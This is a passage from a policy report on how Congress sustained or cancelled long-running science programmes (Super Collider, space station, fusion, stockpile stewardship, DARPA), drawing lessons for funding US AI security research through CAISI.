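Rising costs gave the collider's opponents their best argument, yet the station survived a larger increase. Its estimate more than tripled, while the collider's grew to about two and a half times the original. The pattern of the increases may have mattered more than their size. LIGO's managers made one large correction before most of the construction and then kept to the new figure. The collider's managers had to correct theirs repeatedly, after an official had publicly promised to stop at $5.9 billion. The station's price was at least falling when Congress voted in 1993.

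The budget deficit and the new members elected in 1992 to cut spending also hurt the collider. AIP found that 81 of the 113 new members who took part in the key House vote opposed the project. But without them the House would still have voted to cancel it by about 200 to 110, and it had already voted against the collider in 1992, before the new members arrived.

Jobs explain more of the difference. AIP concluded that the station supported far more jobs, in far more places. A spokesman for the collider complained that it was large enough to attract attention but too small for the lost jobs to outweigh the savings. The collider had suppliers outside Texas, but much of their work was still to come, and few firms defend a project over a contract they have not yet won. Silvex, a metal-plating firm in Maine with 80 employees, was close to winning a $65 million contract when Congress ended the project,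 according to the Portland Press Herald (1993).

This fits Cohen and Noll's theory that large projects survive once enough districts depend on them, but the vote records suggest that party politics mattered too. On 24 June 1993, 85 Democrats and at most 65 Republicans supported the collider, according to AIP's *House Roll Call Vote on Cancellation of Superconducting Super Collider* (1993). Four days later, 108 Democrats and 112 Republicans voted for the station, so about two-thirds of its extra votes came from Republicans. The collider had lost its strongest Republican ally when President Bush, a Texan, left office in January, and accounts differ on how hard Clinton tried to save it. His staff and NASA lobbied energetically for the station. Members who had just spared one expensive project may also have wanted to show that they could cancel another, though the votes can't prove this.

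Foreign partners gave the station some protection. Canada, Japan and European countries had signed up in 1988, so cancelling it would have broken agreements with allies. The station still came within one vote of defeat in 1993. Russia joined too late to affect that vote, but its arrival probably helped in 1994. However, Russia's money troubles delayed the crew's living quarters by more than two years, and NASA could not easily proceed without them. ITER, the international fusion project, later had similar problems. LIGO needed no foreign money for its original construction, so foreign partners seem useful for a very expensive project but unnecessary for a cheaper one.

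A project's size alone is a poor guide to whether Congress will fund it. In fiscal 1994 the House planned to spend $2.1 billion on the station, while the collider was due to receive $640 million, but it was the station that survived. LIGO was much smaller than either, but Congress refused to fund its construction in 1990, when it had no sites and so no local supporters. The first $23.5 million it received would be worth over $50 million today, about twice what the administration wants for CAISI. A new programme with a modest budget may still struggle to get funding if other scientists tell Congress that it won't work.

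All three projects had serious management problems. NASA and LIGO changed how they ran their projects in time to tell sceptics that management had improved. The Department of Energy eventually took control of construction away from the collider's managers, but by then Congress had seen years of critical audits. Better management might have won the collider another year of funding, but the project would still have needed another $9 billion.

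The end of the Cold War weakened the case for both the collider and the station, since Reagan had supported them partly to show that America led the world in science and technology. The timing of the House's first vote to cancel the collider, six months after the Soviet Union collapsed, fits this explanation, although the country was also recovering from a recession. The partnership with Russia then gave the station a new foreign policy purpose, but nothing replaced national prestige as a reason to build the collider.

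The LHC is a useful comparison because it did much the same science as the Super Collider would have done. Riordan, Hoddeson and Kolb point out that it also had growth problems. But it was a smaller machine in an existing tunnel, and CERN, which owns it, receives regular contributions from its member countries under a treaty. When costs rose in 2001, CERN borrowed money and cut other research to finish the machine. The Super Collider's laboratory could not borrow and had no other large programme to cut.

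## Fusion energy research

Fusion research needs a series of machines, most of them larger and more expensive than the last, before anyone can build a power station. The Super Collider, the space station and LIGO each needed Congress to fund only one project until it was finished. The US government has funded fusion research since 1951, and no fusion plant supplies electricity yet.

Fusion, the process that powers the Sun, releases energy by joining the nuclei of light atoms, usually two forms of hydrogen. Much of the fuel could come from seawater. But the fuel, as an electrically charged gas called plasma, has to reach about 100 million °C and stay dense and confined long enough to keep the reaction going. The leading design, the tokamak, holds the plasma in a doughnut-shaped magnetic field. Physicists measure progress by Q, the fusion power produced divided by the power used to heat the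 plasma. A Q of 1 is called breakeven. According to *Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program* (Rowberg, 2000), a history of the programme's funding, a working power plant would need a Q above 10.

### Five budgets and five dates

In July 1976, when Americans were worried about energy supplies, the Energy Research and Development Administration published its *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan*, which tied the date of a demonstration reactor to annual spending. The plan described five paths, called Logics.

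| Path | Pace of funding | Demonstration reactor | Total cost from fiscal 1978, in 1978 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic I | Arbitrary level of research | Perhaps never | – |
| Logic II | Moderate growth | 2005 | $16.2 billion |
| Logic III | Aggressive | 1998 | $15.5 billion |
| Logic IV | Accelerated | 1993 | $14.8 billion |
| Logic V | Maximum effective effort | 1990 | $20.1 billion |

Logic IV would have cost less in total than the slower Logic II, even though it needed more money each year at first. A slower programme has to pay staff and run laboratories for longer, so operating costs would have been $10.1 billion under Logic II and $8.3 billion under Logic IV.

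The dates also depended on results. Under Logic III, the plan's date for a tokamak reactor ranged from 1995, if the research went very well, to 2005, if it went badly. People who cite the plan's 1998 date often leave out this range. If the early physics results were poor, managers would reassess the whole approach in 1982.

### The 1980 Act

Mike McCormack, a Democratic congressman from Washington state, wanted Congress to commit to a faster schedule. The Department of Energy opposed his first bill as unrealistically ambitious, according to Physics Today's *Congress authorizes faster magnetic-fusion program* (1980). President Carter signed a revised version in October 1980.

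The *Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act of 1980* called for an engineering test machine by 1990 and a demonstration plant at the turn of the century. Congress declared in the Act that a shortage of money, not technical barriers, was limiting progress. It estimated that a faster programme would need 25% more money in each of fiscal years 1982 and 1983, and twice the existing budget within seven years.

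The Act does not contain the $20 billion figure that later accounts often give for the programme. It set a twenty-year goal but authorised money only for fiscal 1981, limited to "such sums" as another law provided. The department could sign contracts only up to the amounts in appropriations acts.

Funding soon fell short of the Act's targets. GAO's *Status of DOE's Implementation of the Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act* (1983), a report by Congress's auditor, found that the programme received $466 million in fiscal 1983, 24% less than the $616 million the Act had envisaged. In 1988 Congress appropriated $335 million, compared with the Act's target of $788 million.

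The department dropped both the engineering machine and the demonstration plant. It planned to build one intermediate reactor and then let industry take over, but industry representatives told GAO that companies would not invest heavily until a prototype had shown that fusion could be profitable. The department also stopped building a facility to test which materials could survive inside a reactor. Its research director estimated that the facility could have completed the tests in three to five years, while the smaller machine already available would need 500 to 2,000 years.

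### What Congress paid

Rowberg lists every appropriation for magnetic fusion from 1951 to 2000. The table below compares some of them with the 1976 plan, using his inflation adjustment to put everything in year-2000 dollars.

| Fiscal year | Logic II (reactor in 2005) | Logic III (reactor in 1998) | Appropriated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | $740 million | $1,000 million | $790 million |
| 1983 | $950 million | $1,740 million | $770 million |
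| 1988 | $1,400 million | $2,140 million | $460 million |
| 1995 | $1,460 million | $2,540 million | $410 million |
| 1996 | $1,390 million | $2,080 million | $260 million |

In 1978 and 1979 Congress paid more than Logic II required. From 1980 it paid less, and the gap widened because the plan assumed rising budgets as construction began on larger machines. From 1978 to 1998, Logic III would have cost about $38 billion in year-2000 dollars. Congress appropriated $11 billion, or 29% of that.

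The Reagan administration at first treated fusion better than other energy research and did not propose steep cuts to it until the fiscal 1986 budget request. By then oil prices had fallen. In its plan, the Department of Energy (1985) still considered fusion desirable but saw "less urgency". In 1986 the department finished a large machine at Livermore, California, built to test the main alternative to the tokamak, then closed it for lack of money before running any experiments.

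Congress was also losing confidence in the target dates for fusion. In 1967, its atomic energy committee expected scientists to show within about a decade that fusion was feasible. In the mid-1980s, department officials told the House that practical fusion power was still 40 to 50 years away. Rowberg found that Congress stopped mentioning target dates after the late 1980s. He thought the cost of supporting the programme for another half-century was a major reason Congress steered it towards science.

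### From an energy deadline to a science programme

Researchers again proposed deadlines in 1990, when an advisory committee called for a demonstration fusion plant by 2025 and a commercial one by 2040, starting with an immediate increase in funding (FPAC, 1990). Congress instead cut the appropriation for fiscal 1991 by 17%.

A much larger cut followed in 1995, two years after Congress cancelled the Super Collider. The administration requested $366 million for fusion in fiscal 1996, and Congress gave $244 million, about a third less than the year before. Rowberg writes that the cut was 40%, which does not match his table. Congress also told the department to expect roughly level budgets and to concentrate on the underlying science.

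The department asked its fusion advisers to redesign the programme around the smaller budget. Their January 1996 report replaced the goal of building a power reactor with a mission to advance plasma science, fusion science and fusion technology. According to AIP, the department described the change as a move away from a "schedule-driven" energy programme. Magnetic Fusion Energy became Fusion Energy Sciences, and in 1998 Congress moved it from the department's energy account to its science account.

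Because of the cut, the department abandoned the Tokamak Physics Experiment, a machine it had been designing to run continuously, and in 1997 it closed the country's largest tokamak, at Princeton. In a strategic plan, the Department of Energy (1996) acknowledged that the cut had meant "terminating valuable elements" of American fusion science.

In return, the programme kept two medium-sized tokamaks, expanded research on other designs, won approval for a new, smaller machine and no longer had a deadline to meet. But the advisers had wanted $275 million a year, and Congress provided only about $230 million in each of the next three years. The House Appropriations Committee endorsed the new goals and acknowledged that reduced funding would slow the work. For fiscal 2000, Congress gave $250 million, more than the administration had requested.

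It is hard to tell how much the new mission helped, because Congress had ordered the shift to science and forecast that funding would stay level at the same time. The shift was at least credible, since Congress's atomic energy committee had said as early as 1964 that advances in plasma physics helped to justify the cost of fusion research. Rowberg nevertheless doubted that Congress would have paid so much for plasma physics alone. He called the programme unstable because it needed larger machines to reach its goals, and if it asked for them it might lose the support it had regained.

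AI security managers could make a similar change by promising better ways to test models instead of a reliable defence by 2030. They would be less likely to fail publicly, but legislators who want protection from attacks might see less reason to fund the research.

### ITER and the annual vote

Sharing the cost with other countries was another way to afford a larger machine. ITER, a tokamak under construction in southern France, is designed to produce 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating, a Q of 10. It will not generate electricity. The United States helped design it in the 1990s with the European Union, Japan and Russia.

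In 1998 the partners were due to decide whether to build ITER, but they postponed the decision for three years. Congress then ordered the Department of Energy to leave the project once it had met its commitment to the design work. House appropriators questioned whether the other partners would keep their promises and whether the tokamak was the best technology. The remaining partners designed a smaller, cheaper machine, and in January 2003 President George W. Bush announced that the United States would rejoin the negotiations.

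Congress authorised American participation in ITER in 2005, and the ITER agreement came into force on 24 October 2007. Two months later Congress cut most of the $160 million planned for the project in fiscal 2008, while trimming many programmes to reach a total that President Bush would accept. The Congressional Research Service's *ITER* (2025) puts the final contribution for that year at $37 million in 2023 dollars, about a sixth of the planned amount after adjusting for inflation.

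The agreement barred members from leaving during its first ten years, but it could not make Congress pay. Under the US Constitution, the Treasury can spend only what Congress has appropriated, so the government had taken on an international obligation without securing the money to meet it. In 2023 dollars, the US contribution recovered to $180 million in 2009 and reached $255 million in 2014, then fell to $62 million in 2017, when some senators wanted to withdraw.

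The United States contributes most of its share of ITER by building parts at home and shipping them to France. By the end of 2023, companies, universities and laboratories in 46 states had received ITER contracts. These contracts probably gave the project some political protection, as contracts had for the space station. Contributing parts also made ITER dependent on budgets and factories in many countries, because its partners build different parts of the same machine.

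ITER's managers first expected to finish construction in 2016 and begin experiments in 2020. They now expect full operation in 2039. The Congressional Research Service blames technical complexity, divided responsibility, poor management, cost overruns and the pandemic. A late decision to line the reactor with tungsten instead of beryllium added about $1 billion. The estimated American share has risen to $6.5 billion, from $2.1–3.2 billion in 2008 (in 2023 dollars).

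ITER's growing cost also limited fusion research within the United States. Between 2007 and 2014, the US fusion budget grew by 38% after inflation, but the part left after paying for ITER grew by only 3%.

### Is fusion late because governments underfunded it?

Supporters of fusion often say that the reactor never came because Congress never paid for it. The 1976 plan gives them a strong case. It warned that low funding might never produce a reactor, and Congress spent far less than even the plan's path to a reactor in 2005 required. The cancelled machines were necessary steps, and skill could not have made up for the missing materials data. Rowberg thought that with enough money a demonstration plant might have been running on the schedule researchers had proposed.

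However, a machine that Congress did pay for also fell short. The department built the $314 million tokamak at Princeton to reach breakeven, which it expected in 1986. When the machine closed in 1997, its best Q was below 0.3. One reason was that plasmas lost energy faster when heated more strongly, which the planners of 1976 had not fully foreseen. Late funding delayed some experiments, but it probably doesn't explain most of the shortfall. The world's best tokamaks had reached a Q of only about 0.6 by 2000.

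By 2000, Europe and Japan both had considerably larger fusion programmes than the United States, but neither was close to a power plant. They did not spend at the rate of Logic III either, so their experience can't prove that a larger effort would have failed. ITER, though, has received billions of dollars and is still many years behind schedule.

Low funding is therefore enough to explain why America had no demonstration reactor in 1998, but full funding would not have guaranteed one. Slow progress also gave Congress a reason to cut funding, and the cuts removed the machines that might have produced better results. With more money, the country would probably have learned sooner whether fusion was practical, which might have been worth paying for even if the answer was no.

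### Private money and another road map

Private investors have recently taken on some of the risk. By 2024 at least 45 companies were working on commercial fusion, and their trade body, the Fusion Industry Association, reported that they had raised more than $7.1 billion, a total that approached $10 billion in 2025. In the association's 2024 survey, 70% of companies expected fusion to supply electricity to a grid by the end of 2035. These companies are trying to attract investors, so their forecasts deserve at least as much doubt as the government's earlier ones. Private funding can continue when Congress cuts fusion budgets, but investors may leave if results take too long.

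Scientific progress in fusion has been encouraging. In 2022, a laser experiment at the National Ignition Facility, a weapons research site, passed breakeven. A commercial plant has to do much more. In early 2026, the Congressional Research Service's *Toward Commercial Fusion Energy* reported that only one project claimed to have met even the first of three technical conditions for such a plant.

Federal funding has grown more slowly than private investment. The administration asked for $1.01 billion for fiscal 2024, up from $763 million the year before, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Fusion Energy*. Congress provided $790 million, and the same amount in 2025. Adjusted for inflation, that is well below the 1977 peak.

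The government has also returned to planning for electricity from fusion. GAO's *Fusion Energy* (2025) found that the department's work on commercialisation needed better planning, much as GAO had found in 1983. The department published a new road map in June 2026, while the administration proposed a cut of roughly $40 million in its fiscal 2027 budget (Marshall, *DOE unveils road map to develop fusion for electricity*, 2026). In September, Zoe Lofgren and Jay Obernolte, who have also worked on CAISI's funding, introduced a new fusion bill (House Committee on Science, Space and Technology, *Lofgren and Obernolte Lead Introduction of American Leadership in Fusion Act*, 2026).

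## Nuclear stockpile stewardship

In the 1990s, Congress cut magnetic fusion research but gave the Department of Energy far more money for stockpile stewardship, the work of keeping US nuclear weapons safe and reliable without exploding any of them. Like fusion research, the programme had no clear end, because nobody could say when scientists would understand ageing warheads well enough to stop studying them. But every year the weapons laboratories had to tell the government whether the warheads still worked.

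### Ageing weapons without tests

During the Cold War, the United States built about 70,000 nuclear warheads and carried out more than 1,000 test explosions. Designers regularly replaced old warheads with newly tested ones, so they had less need to know how a weapon would behave after forty years. In 1992 Congress used an appropriations act to ban testing for nine months, and President Clinton later extended the ban. The moratorium was still in effect in December 2025. President Trump had recently suggested resuming tests, but the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025) found it unclear whether the policy would change.

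A modern warhead explodes in two stages. Ordinary explosives crush a plutonium core, called the pit, until it starts a nuclear chain reaction. X-rays from that explosion then set off a larger second stage. Over the years the plutonium decays and fills with tiny helium bubbles, the explosives can change chemically, and the warhead's tritium, a form of hydrogen, decays by about 5% a year. Engineers can take a warhead apart and measure these changes, but to judge whether the changes matter, they need either a nuclear test or a very detailed understanding of the explosion.

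### Replacing the tests

In 1993 Victor Reis, who ran the US Department of Energy's weapons work, brought together senior staff from its three weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Sandia and Livermore. *The Big Science of Stockpile Stewardship* (Reis, Hanrahan and Levedahl, 2016) describes the team's plan to replace test explosions with computer simulations, which scientists would check against smaller experiments and the records of old tests.

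If inspectors find a small crack in the explosive around a pit, scientists can add the crack to a simulation that already reproduces past tests of that warhead and see whether the pit still implodes evenly. They can also build a mock pit from a different metal, surround it with explosive that has the same crack, and x-ray it as it implodes. They study real plutonium at the Nevada test site, in amounts too small to sustain a chain reaction.

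Congress wrote the programme into law later that year. The law's stated purpose was to preserve the country's "core intellectual and technical competencies" in nuclear weapons, so keeping skilled people was a goal in its own right. Each of the three laboratories got a major new building project, which probably helped them agree on the plan.

The simulations needed computers about 10,000 times as fast as the best available in 1993, and the planners wanted them within ten years, before the last scientists with testing experience retired. The programme met that target, and by 2016 its computers were another 200 times faster.

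Research on plutonium also gave Congress more time before it had to pay for replacement pits. The country had closed its only factory for making pits in quantity, and many experts feared that the helium bubbles would merge into large holes and weaken the metal. To find out sooner, scientists made samples age faster by mixing in a form of plutonium that decays more quickly. The holes did not appear, and in 2006 Los Alamos and Livermore estimated that most types of pit would last at least 85 years. The scientists still lacked complete data on how old plutonium behaves when explosives crush it.

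### Thirty years of appropriations

Reis's team expected the programme to cost $4 billion to $5 billion a year for ten years, about as much as the testing programme it replaced. Congress pays for it through an annual appropriation called Weapons Activities. The money normally has no expiry date, but nothing guarantees the next year's amount.

Even so, Congress continued to fund the programme. *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (Medalia, 2009) reports that Congress appropriated $68.9 billion from fiscal 1996 to 2008, an average of $5.3 billion a year. Appropriations averaged 1.9% more than the administration requested and grew by 5.2% a year before adjusting for inflation. For fiscal 2016, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which runs the programme within the Department of Energy, requested an increase of $891 million, to about $8.8 billion. By fiscal 2024 the appropriation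 was about $19 billion, more than double the 1998 level after adjusting for inflation.

Much of this money pays for factories and repairs. In 1997 Reis said that about half of the programme's spending went on making replacement parts and modernising the plants. Much of the 2016 increase was for refurbishing warheads and rebuilding plutonium and uranium facilities.

The scientists therefore had to compete with the factories for a growing budget. In 2008 the director of Livermore told senators that lower funding for simulation was reducing the laboratory's ability to improve its weapons models. The National Academies' *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) reported that declining funds had hurt morale among the laboratories' scientists. In testimony to Congress, the head of U.S. Strategic Command, which is responsible for nuclear forces, acknowledged accepting some risk in the science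 programmes every year to make room for refurbishing warheads. More recently the NNSA told GAO that many of its research facilities were decades old.

### A report the President has to receive

Clinton first ordered the annual assessment in 1995, and Congress made it a legal requirement in the defence authorisation for fiscal 2003. *The Annual Assessment Reporting Process* (Shalles, 2020) describes how it works at Los Alamos.

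In January the NNSA sends the laboratory its instructions. Staff at Los Alamos and Sandia then draft a report on each type of warhead they are responsible for, using inspections of dismantled weapons, flight tests, experiments and simulations. In February the Los Alamos director appoints a red team of experts to look for mistakes in the drafts and question the people who wrote them. Four teams from Livermore, the rival design laboratory, separately assess the Los Alamos warheads.

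After hearing from these groups, each director signs a letter by 30 September. It goes to the secretaries of energy and defence, and to the Nuclear Weapons Council, a joint body of their two departments. The head of Strategic Command takes advice from retired weapons experts and signs a separate letter by 1 December. The council attaches all the letters to a report from the two secretaries and sends the package to the President by 1 February. The President must forward it to Congress by 15 March and may add comments. The directors' letters therefore reach Congress even if a secretary disagrees with them.

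By law, each laboratory director must say every year whether the country needs a nuclear test to resolve a problem and whether the laboratory's scientific tools and methods are adequate. The directors can therefore warn Congress each year if the research is falling behind.

The reports cost little to produce. According to Shalles, they summarise work already under way, and nobody runs experiments or calculations specially for them. But a director can't sign with confidence unless that work continues, so officials' need for a report every March helps to justify experiments that may take twenty years. NIST's target for CAISI's published evaluations has no comparable link to long-term research.

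### The bargain over the test-ban treaty

Clinton wanted the United States to join a treaty banning all nuclear explosions, which required the approval of two-thirds of the Senate. A more limited test ban in 1963 offered a precedent for winning over doubters. The military chiefs supported it on condition that the government kept the weapons laboratories strong, among other safeguards, and the Senate approved it 80 to 19.

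In 1995 Clinton announced six safeguards of his own, including the stewardship programme, modern laboratories and the ability to resume testing. If officials lost confidence in a vital warhead, the President would be prepared to leave the treaty. Clinton also said that the laboratory directors had assured him they could maintain the weapons without tests. Because the treaty's prospects depended partly on that assurance, the directors were in a strong position to say what this work would cost.

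The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1998), the record of a hearing in October 1997, shows how the bargain worked. Pete Domenici, who chaired the subcommittee that funded the programme, represented New Mexico, home of two of the laboratories. The subcommittee's senior Democrat, Harry Reid, represented Nevada, where the test site is. Reid asked Federico Peña, the energy secretary, whether the planned $4.5 billion a year contained any "fat", and whether officials could still certify the weapons with $4.1 billion. Peña said they needed the full amount.

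That answer made a cut politically dangerous, because a senator who proposed one might later be blamed for weapons that nobody could vouch for. Obernolte had no such argument for giving CAISI $100 million. But the $4.5 billion figure was less certain than it sounded. The original estimate was about $4 billion, and Harold Smith, a defence official at the same hearing, would not vouch for the figures for later years without more study.

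The Senate still rejected the treaty in October 1999, by 51 votes to 48. Brent Scowcroft, Henry Kissinger and John Deutch, all former senior national security officials, had told senators that the programme was too immature for anyone to judge whether it could replace testing. Domenici, who had helped to fund the programme, voted against the treaty.

The safeguards never took legal effect, but funding for the programme continued. The 1993 law and the moratorium were still in place, and the warheads were still ageing. The programme also had supporters on both sides of the treaty debate. Jesse Helms, who led the opposition, said he had no problem with the safeguards, and the Senate had adopted them without objection before it rejected the treaty.

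A later bargain was less durable. In 2010 the Senate approved New START, a treaty with Russia limiting nuclear weapons, after the administration promised more money to modernise the weapons plants. A Republican critic of the test ban argues in the New Paradigms Forum's *CTBT and the Senate* that the deal's "slow-motion collapse" is the main reason many Republicans now oppose the test-ban treaty. Automatic budget cuts in fiscal 2014 delayed the refurbishment of one of the main bombs.

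### The National Ignition Facility

The National Ignition Facility (NIF) at Livermore, the programme's most expensive machine, came close to losing its funding. It is a stadium-sized laser whose 192 beams heat and crush a tiny capsule of hydrogen fuel. Scientists wanted to achieve ignition, the point at which fusion releases more energy than the laser delivers to the target, so that they could study some of the conditions inside an exploding warhead.

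| Estimate | Total cost | Laser complete | Ignition expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original plan, 1995 | $2.1 billion | 2002 | 2003 |
| Department of Energy, June 2000 | $3.3 billion | 2008 | 2010 |
| GAO, August 2000 | $3.9 billion | 2008 | 2010 |
| Outcome | $3.5 billion | 2009 | Achieved December 2022 |

GAO's figure is higher than the department's because it includes related research, such as designing the target capsules. GAO's *National Ignition Facility* (2000) blamed poor management at Livermore and weak oversight by the department. Rowberg (2001), in *The National Ignition Facility*, found that Livermore had little experience managing such large engineering projects and had underestimated how hard it would be to assemble the laser in clean conditions. The original budget had a reserve of only 15% for surprises. Project staff recognised serious problems in March 1999, but on 11 June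 the energy secretary, Bill Richardson, said publicly that NIF was on time and on budget.

That September, Congress told the department to produce a new plan by June 2000 or prepare to shut the project down. The department sent "interim" figures and no shutdown plan. Congress still appropriated $199 million for the project for fiscal 2001, $125 million more than the original request. More than half of the increase came from elsewhere in the weapons programme. Congress also withheld $69 million until the NNSA had considered a smaller laser and certified that construction was on schedule and within its new budget.

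The NNSA gave the certification in April 2001 and recommended building all 192 beams. This was a weak check because the agency was certifying its own project. GAO reported two months later that NIF still had no independent outside review and that the three laboratories disagreed about how useful it would be. The project survived partly because the department, unlike the Super Collider's laboratory, could move money from other work to cover the overrun.

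Simulations had suggested that the finished laser could achieve ignition, its scientific goal, but a dedicated campaign ended in September 2012 without doing so. Later experiments and better simulations showed that small flaws distorted the implosion much more than scientists had expected. Even the plastic film holding the capsule, about a thousandth as thick as a human hair, disturbed the implosion.

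Congress asked the NNSA to explain what was preventing ignition, set a new schedule and judge whether NIF could succeed. According to slides by Quintenz, an NNSA official, Congress also asked what would happen if the agency moved ignition money to refurbishing warheads. In December 2012 the agency replied that it had no compelling evidence that its approach would fail, but that it was too early to say whether it would work. AIP reported that a later plan set a 2020 deadline for deciding whether ignition was achievable. Scientific American reported that officials and Congress were preparing a new direction for the laser, with more time for weapons experiments.

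On 5 December 2022, NIF achieved ignition, ten years after the missed deadline and nineteen years after the original target date. The laser delivered 2.05 megajoules to the target and the fusion reaction released 3.15 megajoules, about 1.5 times as much. The laser had drawn roughly 300 megajoules from the grid, so the result was still far from practical power generation.

NIF could go that long without ignition because it had other uses. The department had planned to use about 85% of NIF's experiments for weapons physics, and many of these did not need ignition. But the laboratories approved the warheads every year without ignition, which weakened the claim that it was essential to maintaining them.

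### Was the programme larger than it needed to be?

Some critics think the laboratories invented difficult problems to protect their budgets. Greg Mello argued in *The Stockpile Stewardship Charade*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, that the programme gave the laboratories "guaranteed growth in funding" and that many of its challenges had nothing to do with maintaining weapons. He and Tri-Valley CAREs, a campaign group based near Livermore, discussed a smaller alternative called curatorship. Engineers would inspect the existing warheads and replace worn parts with parts as close as possible to the originals. Avoiding design changes would reduce the need for new experiments.

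The Navy's refurbishment of the W76, the most numerous US warhead, gives this argument some support. Barry Hannah, who chaired the project's oversight group, told Medalia that engineers had kept the basic design and copied the original manufacturing methods wherever they did not fully understand them. But copying was also difficult, and the Navy put considerable effort into restoring production of one material, Fogbank. A curator would also have needed the plutonium research to know when to replace the pits, but a smaller programme could have done it without building NIF.

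The Federation of American Scientists' *The Stockpile Stewardship Program* found that all the programme's major components were well over budget and behind schedule, but that the programme had given scientists a much better understanding of the weapons. This leaves open whether they could have learned enough from a cheaper programme.

Other critics disagreed about the programme's purpose. The Arms Control Association's *Report Criticizes Stockpile Stewardship Program* (1997) summarised a complaint by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, that the department was seeking the ability to design advanced new weapons without tests. *From Stewardship to Transformation* (2025), published by CGSR, a policy centre at Livermore, argued that the system was badly equipped to design and produce new weapons in quantity. Both could be right, since a laboratory can keep its design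 skills while the country lacks the factories to build what it designs.

More fundamentally, outsiders can't check whether the method works. Every annual assessment up to 2016 approved the stockpile, but a method that missed a serious fault could have produced the same reports. *Stockpile stewardship in the light of national ignition campaign experience* (Sharp and Wood-Schultz, 2017) argues that the programme carries uncontrolled risk because it has no proven way to reveal a weapon that does not work properly. Experiments at the National Ignition Facility (NIF) showed scientists that their predictions were wrong, but the equivalent experiment for a complete warhead would be a nuclear test. The comparison is limited because the warheads are close to designs that worked in past tests, while NIF was attempting something new.

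The red teams and rival laboratories make it harder to hide a mistake, but they rely on much of the same data, and their members mostly come from the weapons community. There is also pressure to report good news. At the 1997 hearing, Senator Thad Cochran called it "unthinkable" to announce a serious flaw in the weapons to the world. In 2023 GAO did publish a count of 90 known cases in which weapons fell short of a requirement or needed restrictions on their use, 30 of them involving safety. Officials said that none was serious enough to warrant removing a weapon from the stockpile, but the public could not see the evidence for that judgement.

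### How AI security research compares

AI security researchers face a similar problem. They can't test a model by letting it attack a real power grid, so they have to draw conclusions from smaller experiments. Officials also need regular answers, because companies keep releasing new models. An annual assessment of the most capable models could give long-term research a similar role, particularly if the law required assessors to say whether their testing methods were good enough.

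The government owns its warheads, and its scientists have the blueprints and can take a weapon apart whenever they choose. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute, by contrast, mostly study models that belong to companies. A director who had to certify models without a legal right to examine them would be guessing.

The warheads also change slowly, so a result about plutonium from 2006 is still useful twenty years later, while an AI company may replace a model within months. Weapons scientists can check their simulations against more than 1,000 past explosions, but AI researchers have only a short record of serious incidents, mostly involving models that companies have since replaced.

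CAISI also lacks the political support that the weapons laboratories had from the start. The laboratories employed thousands of people, and senators from New Mexico and Nevada helped control their budget. The military needed their work, and a director who lost confidence in a warhead could recommend a nuclear test. CAISI can report a problem with a company's model but cannot make the company fix it.

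## DARPA and ARPA-E

The weapons laboratories kept their funding partly because the military needed their work every year. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) also works for the military, but it expects most of its projects to fail. The Eisenhower administration founded it as ARPA in 1958, after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite. Its managers paid for the network that grew into the internet and for much of America's early research on AI. In 2007, Congress copied DARPA's design for an energy research agency, ARPA-E, and Britain later copied it for ARIA.

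### How the model works

DARPA has no laboratories. Its programme managers, of whom there are about 100, fund research by outside teams. Most are on loan from universities and companies for three to five years. A manager with an idea for a programme has to convince the agency's director. George Heilmeier, who became director in 1975, judged proposals using a fixed list of questions, including what was new about the idea, how to measure success and what "mid-term exams" would show progress. DARPA managers still use a version of his list.

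Suppose a manager has $10 million a year for three years to find a defence against prompt injection. In the first year she pays ten teams $1 million each. Half miss their milestones and lose their funding, so five teams get $2 million each in the second year, and the best two get $5 million each in the third. Eight of the ten approaches have ended, but the programme has cost $10 million every year and Congress has not had to vote on any of the failures. Taking all ten teams through the same three stages would have cost $80 million instead of $30 million.

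The savings depend on milestones that predict the final result. A team with a slow but sound method may miss its first milestone, and a team that blocks every known attack may meet it but be unable to stop new attacks. The program manager may also have left by the time anyone learns that the milestone was a poor predictor.

### AI research and the Mansfield Amendment

*Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) traces DARPA's support for computer research up to the early 1990s. DARPA commissioned the history and paid for most of the work, but then withdrew its support because the head of its computing office thought a favourable book would look like a whitewash and a critical one would help the agency's enemies.

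In the 1960s ARPA's computing office gave most of its money to a few universities, including MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford. Managers often approved proposals within weeks, and some centres' contracts came up for renewal only every three years. Allen Newell, an AI pioneer at Carnegie Mellon, recalled telling the agency only "in sort of general terms" how his group would use the money. The office's first director, J. C. R. Licklider, helped to develop MIT's proposal for a large project and apparently reviewed it without outside advice before sending it to ARPA's director for approval. He later returned to MIT to run the project. Researchers at the favoured universities had unusually secure funding, but others had little chance of joining them.

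In 1969 Congress adopted an amendment to the defence authorisation by Senator Mike Mansfield, a Montana Democrat, that barred the Pentagon from funding research without a direct and apparent link to a specific military function. Mansfield thought the Vietnam War had shown that the Defense Department was out of control, and he wanted civilian agencies such as the National Science Foundation to pay for basic research. Congress dropped the strict rule a year later, but the department kept the policies it had written to comply. In 1972 ARPA added "Defense" to its name and became DARPA.

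Larry Roberts, who ran the computing office at the time, said its requests to Congress for AI funding began to emphasise the possible impact and leave out the theory. The office also had to take on more development work to justify the research. Heilmeier, who thought DARPA had become too much like the National Science Foundation, then pressed AI researchers for results that many could not promise.

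### Selling Strategic Computing

By 1982 Robert Kahn, the computing office's director, believed that years of tight budgets had left the country with more good computer researchers than it was funding. He proposed a six-year programme in microchips, faster computers and AI, costing $648 million to $730 million. Japan had just announced a large AI project, which gave him a reason for urgency.

Kahn did not want to say what the military would get for the money, or when. He compared being asked to do so to asking the explorers Lewis and Clark what they were going to find. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, privately sounded out members of Congress and decided he could not sell the programme without promising specific results. *Computer technology*, a review of the book in Issues in Science and Technology, points out that the plan DARPA published in October 1983 therefore promised three products,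 one for each armed service.

| Product | Customer | What DARPA promised in 1983 | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous land vehicle | Army | Drive 50 km across country at up to 60 km/h, scout a target and report back | Passed obstacle tests in 1987; DARPA ended the project before the vehicle could do the mission |
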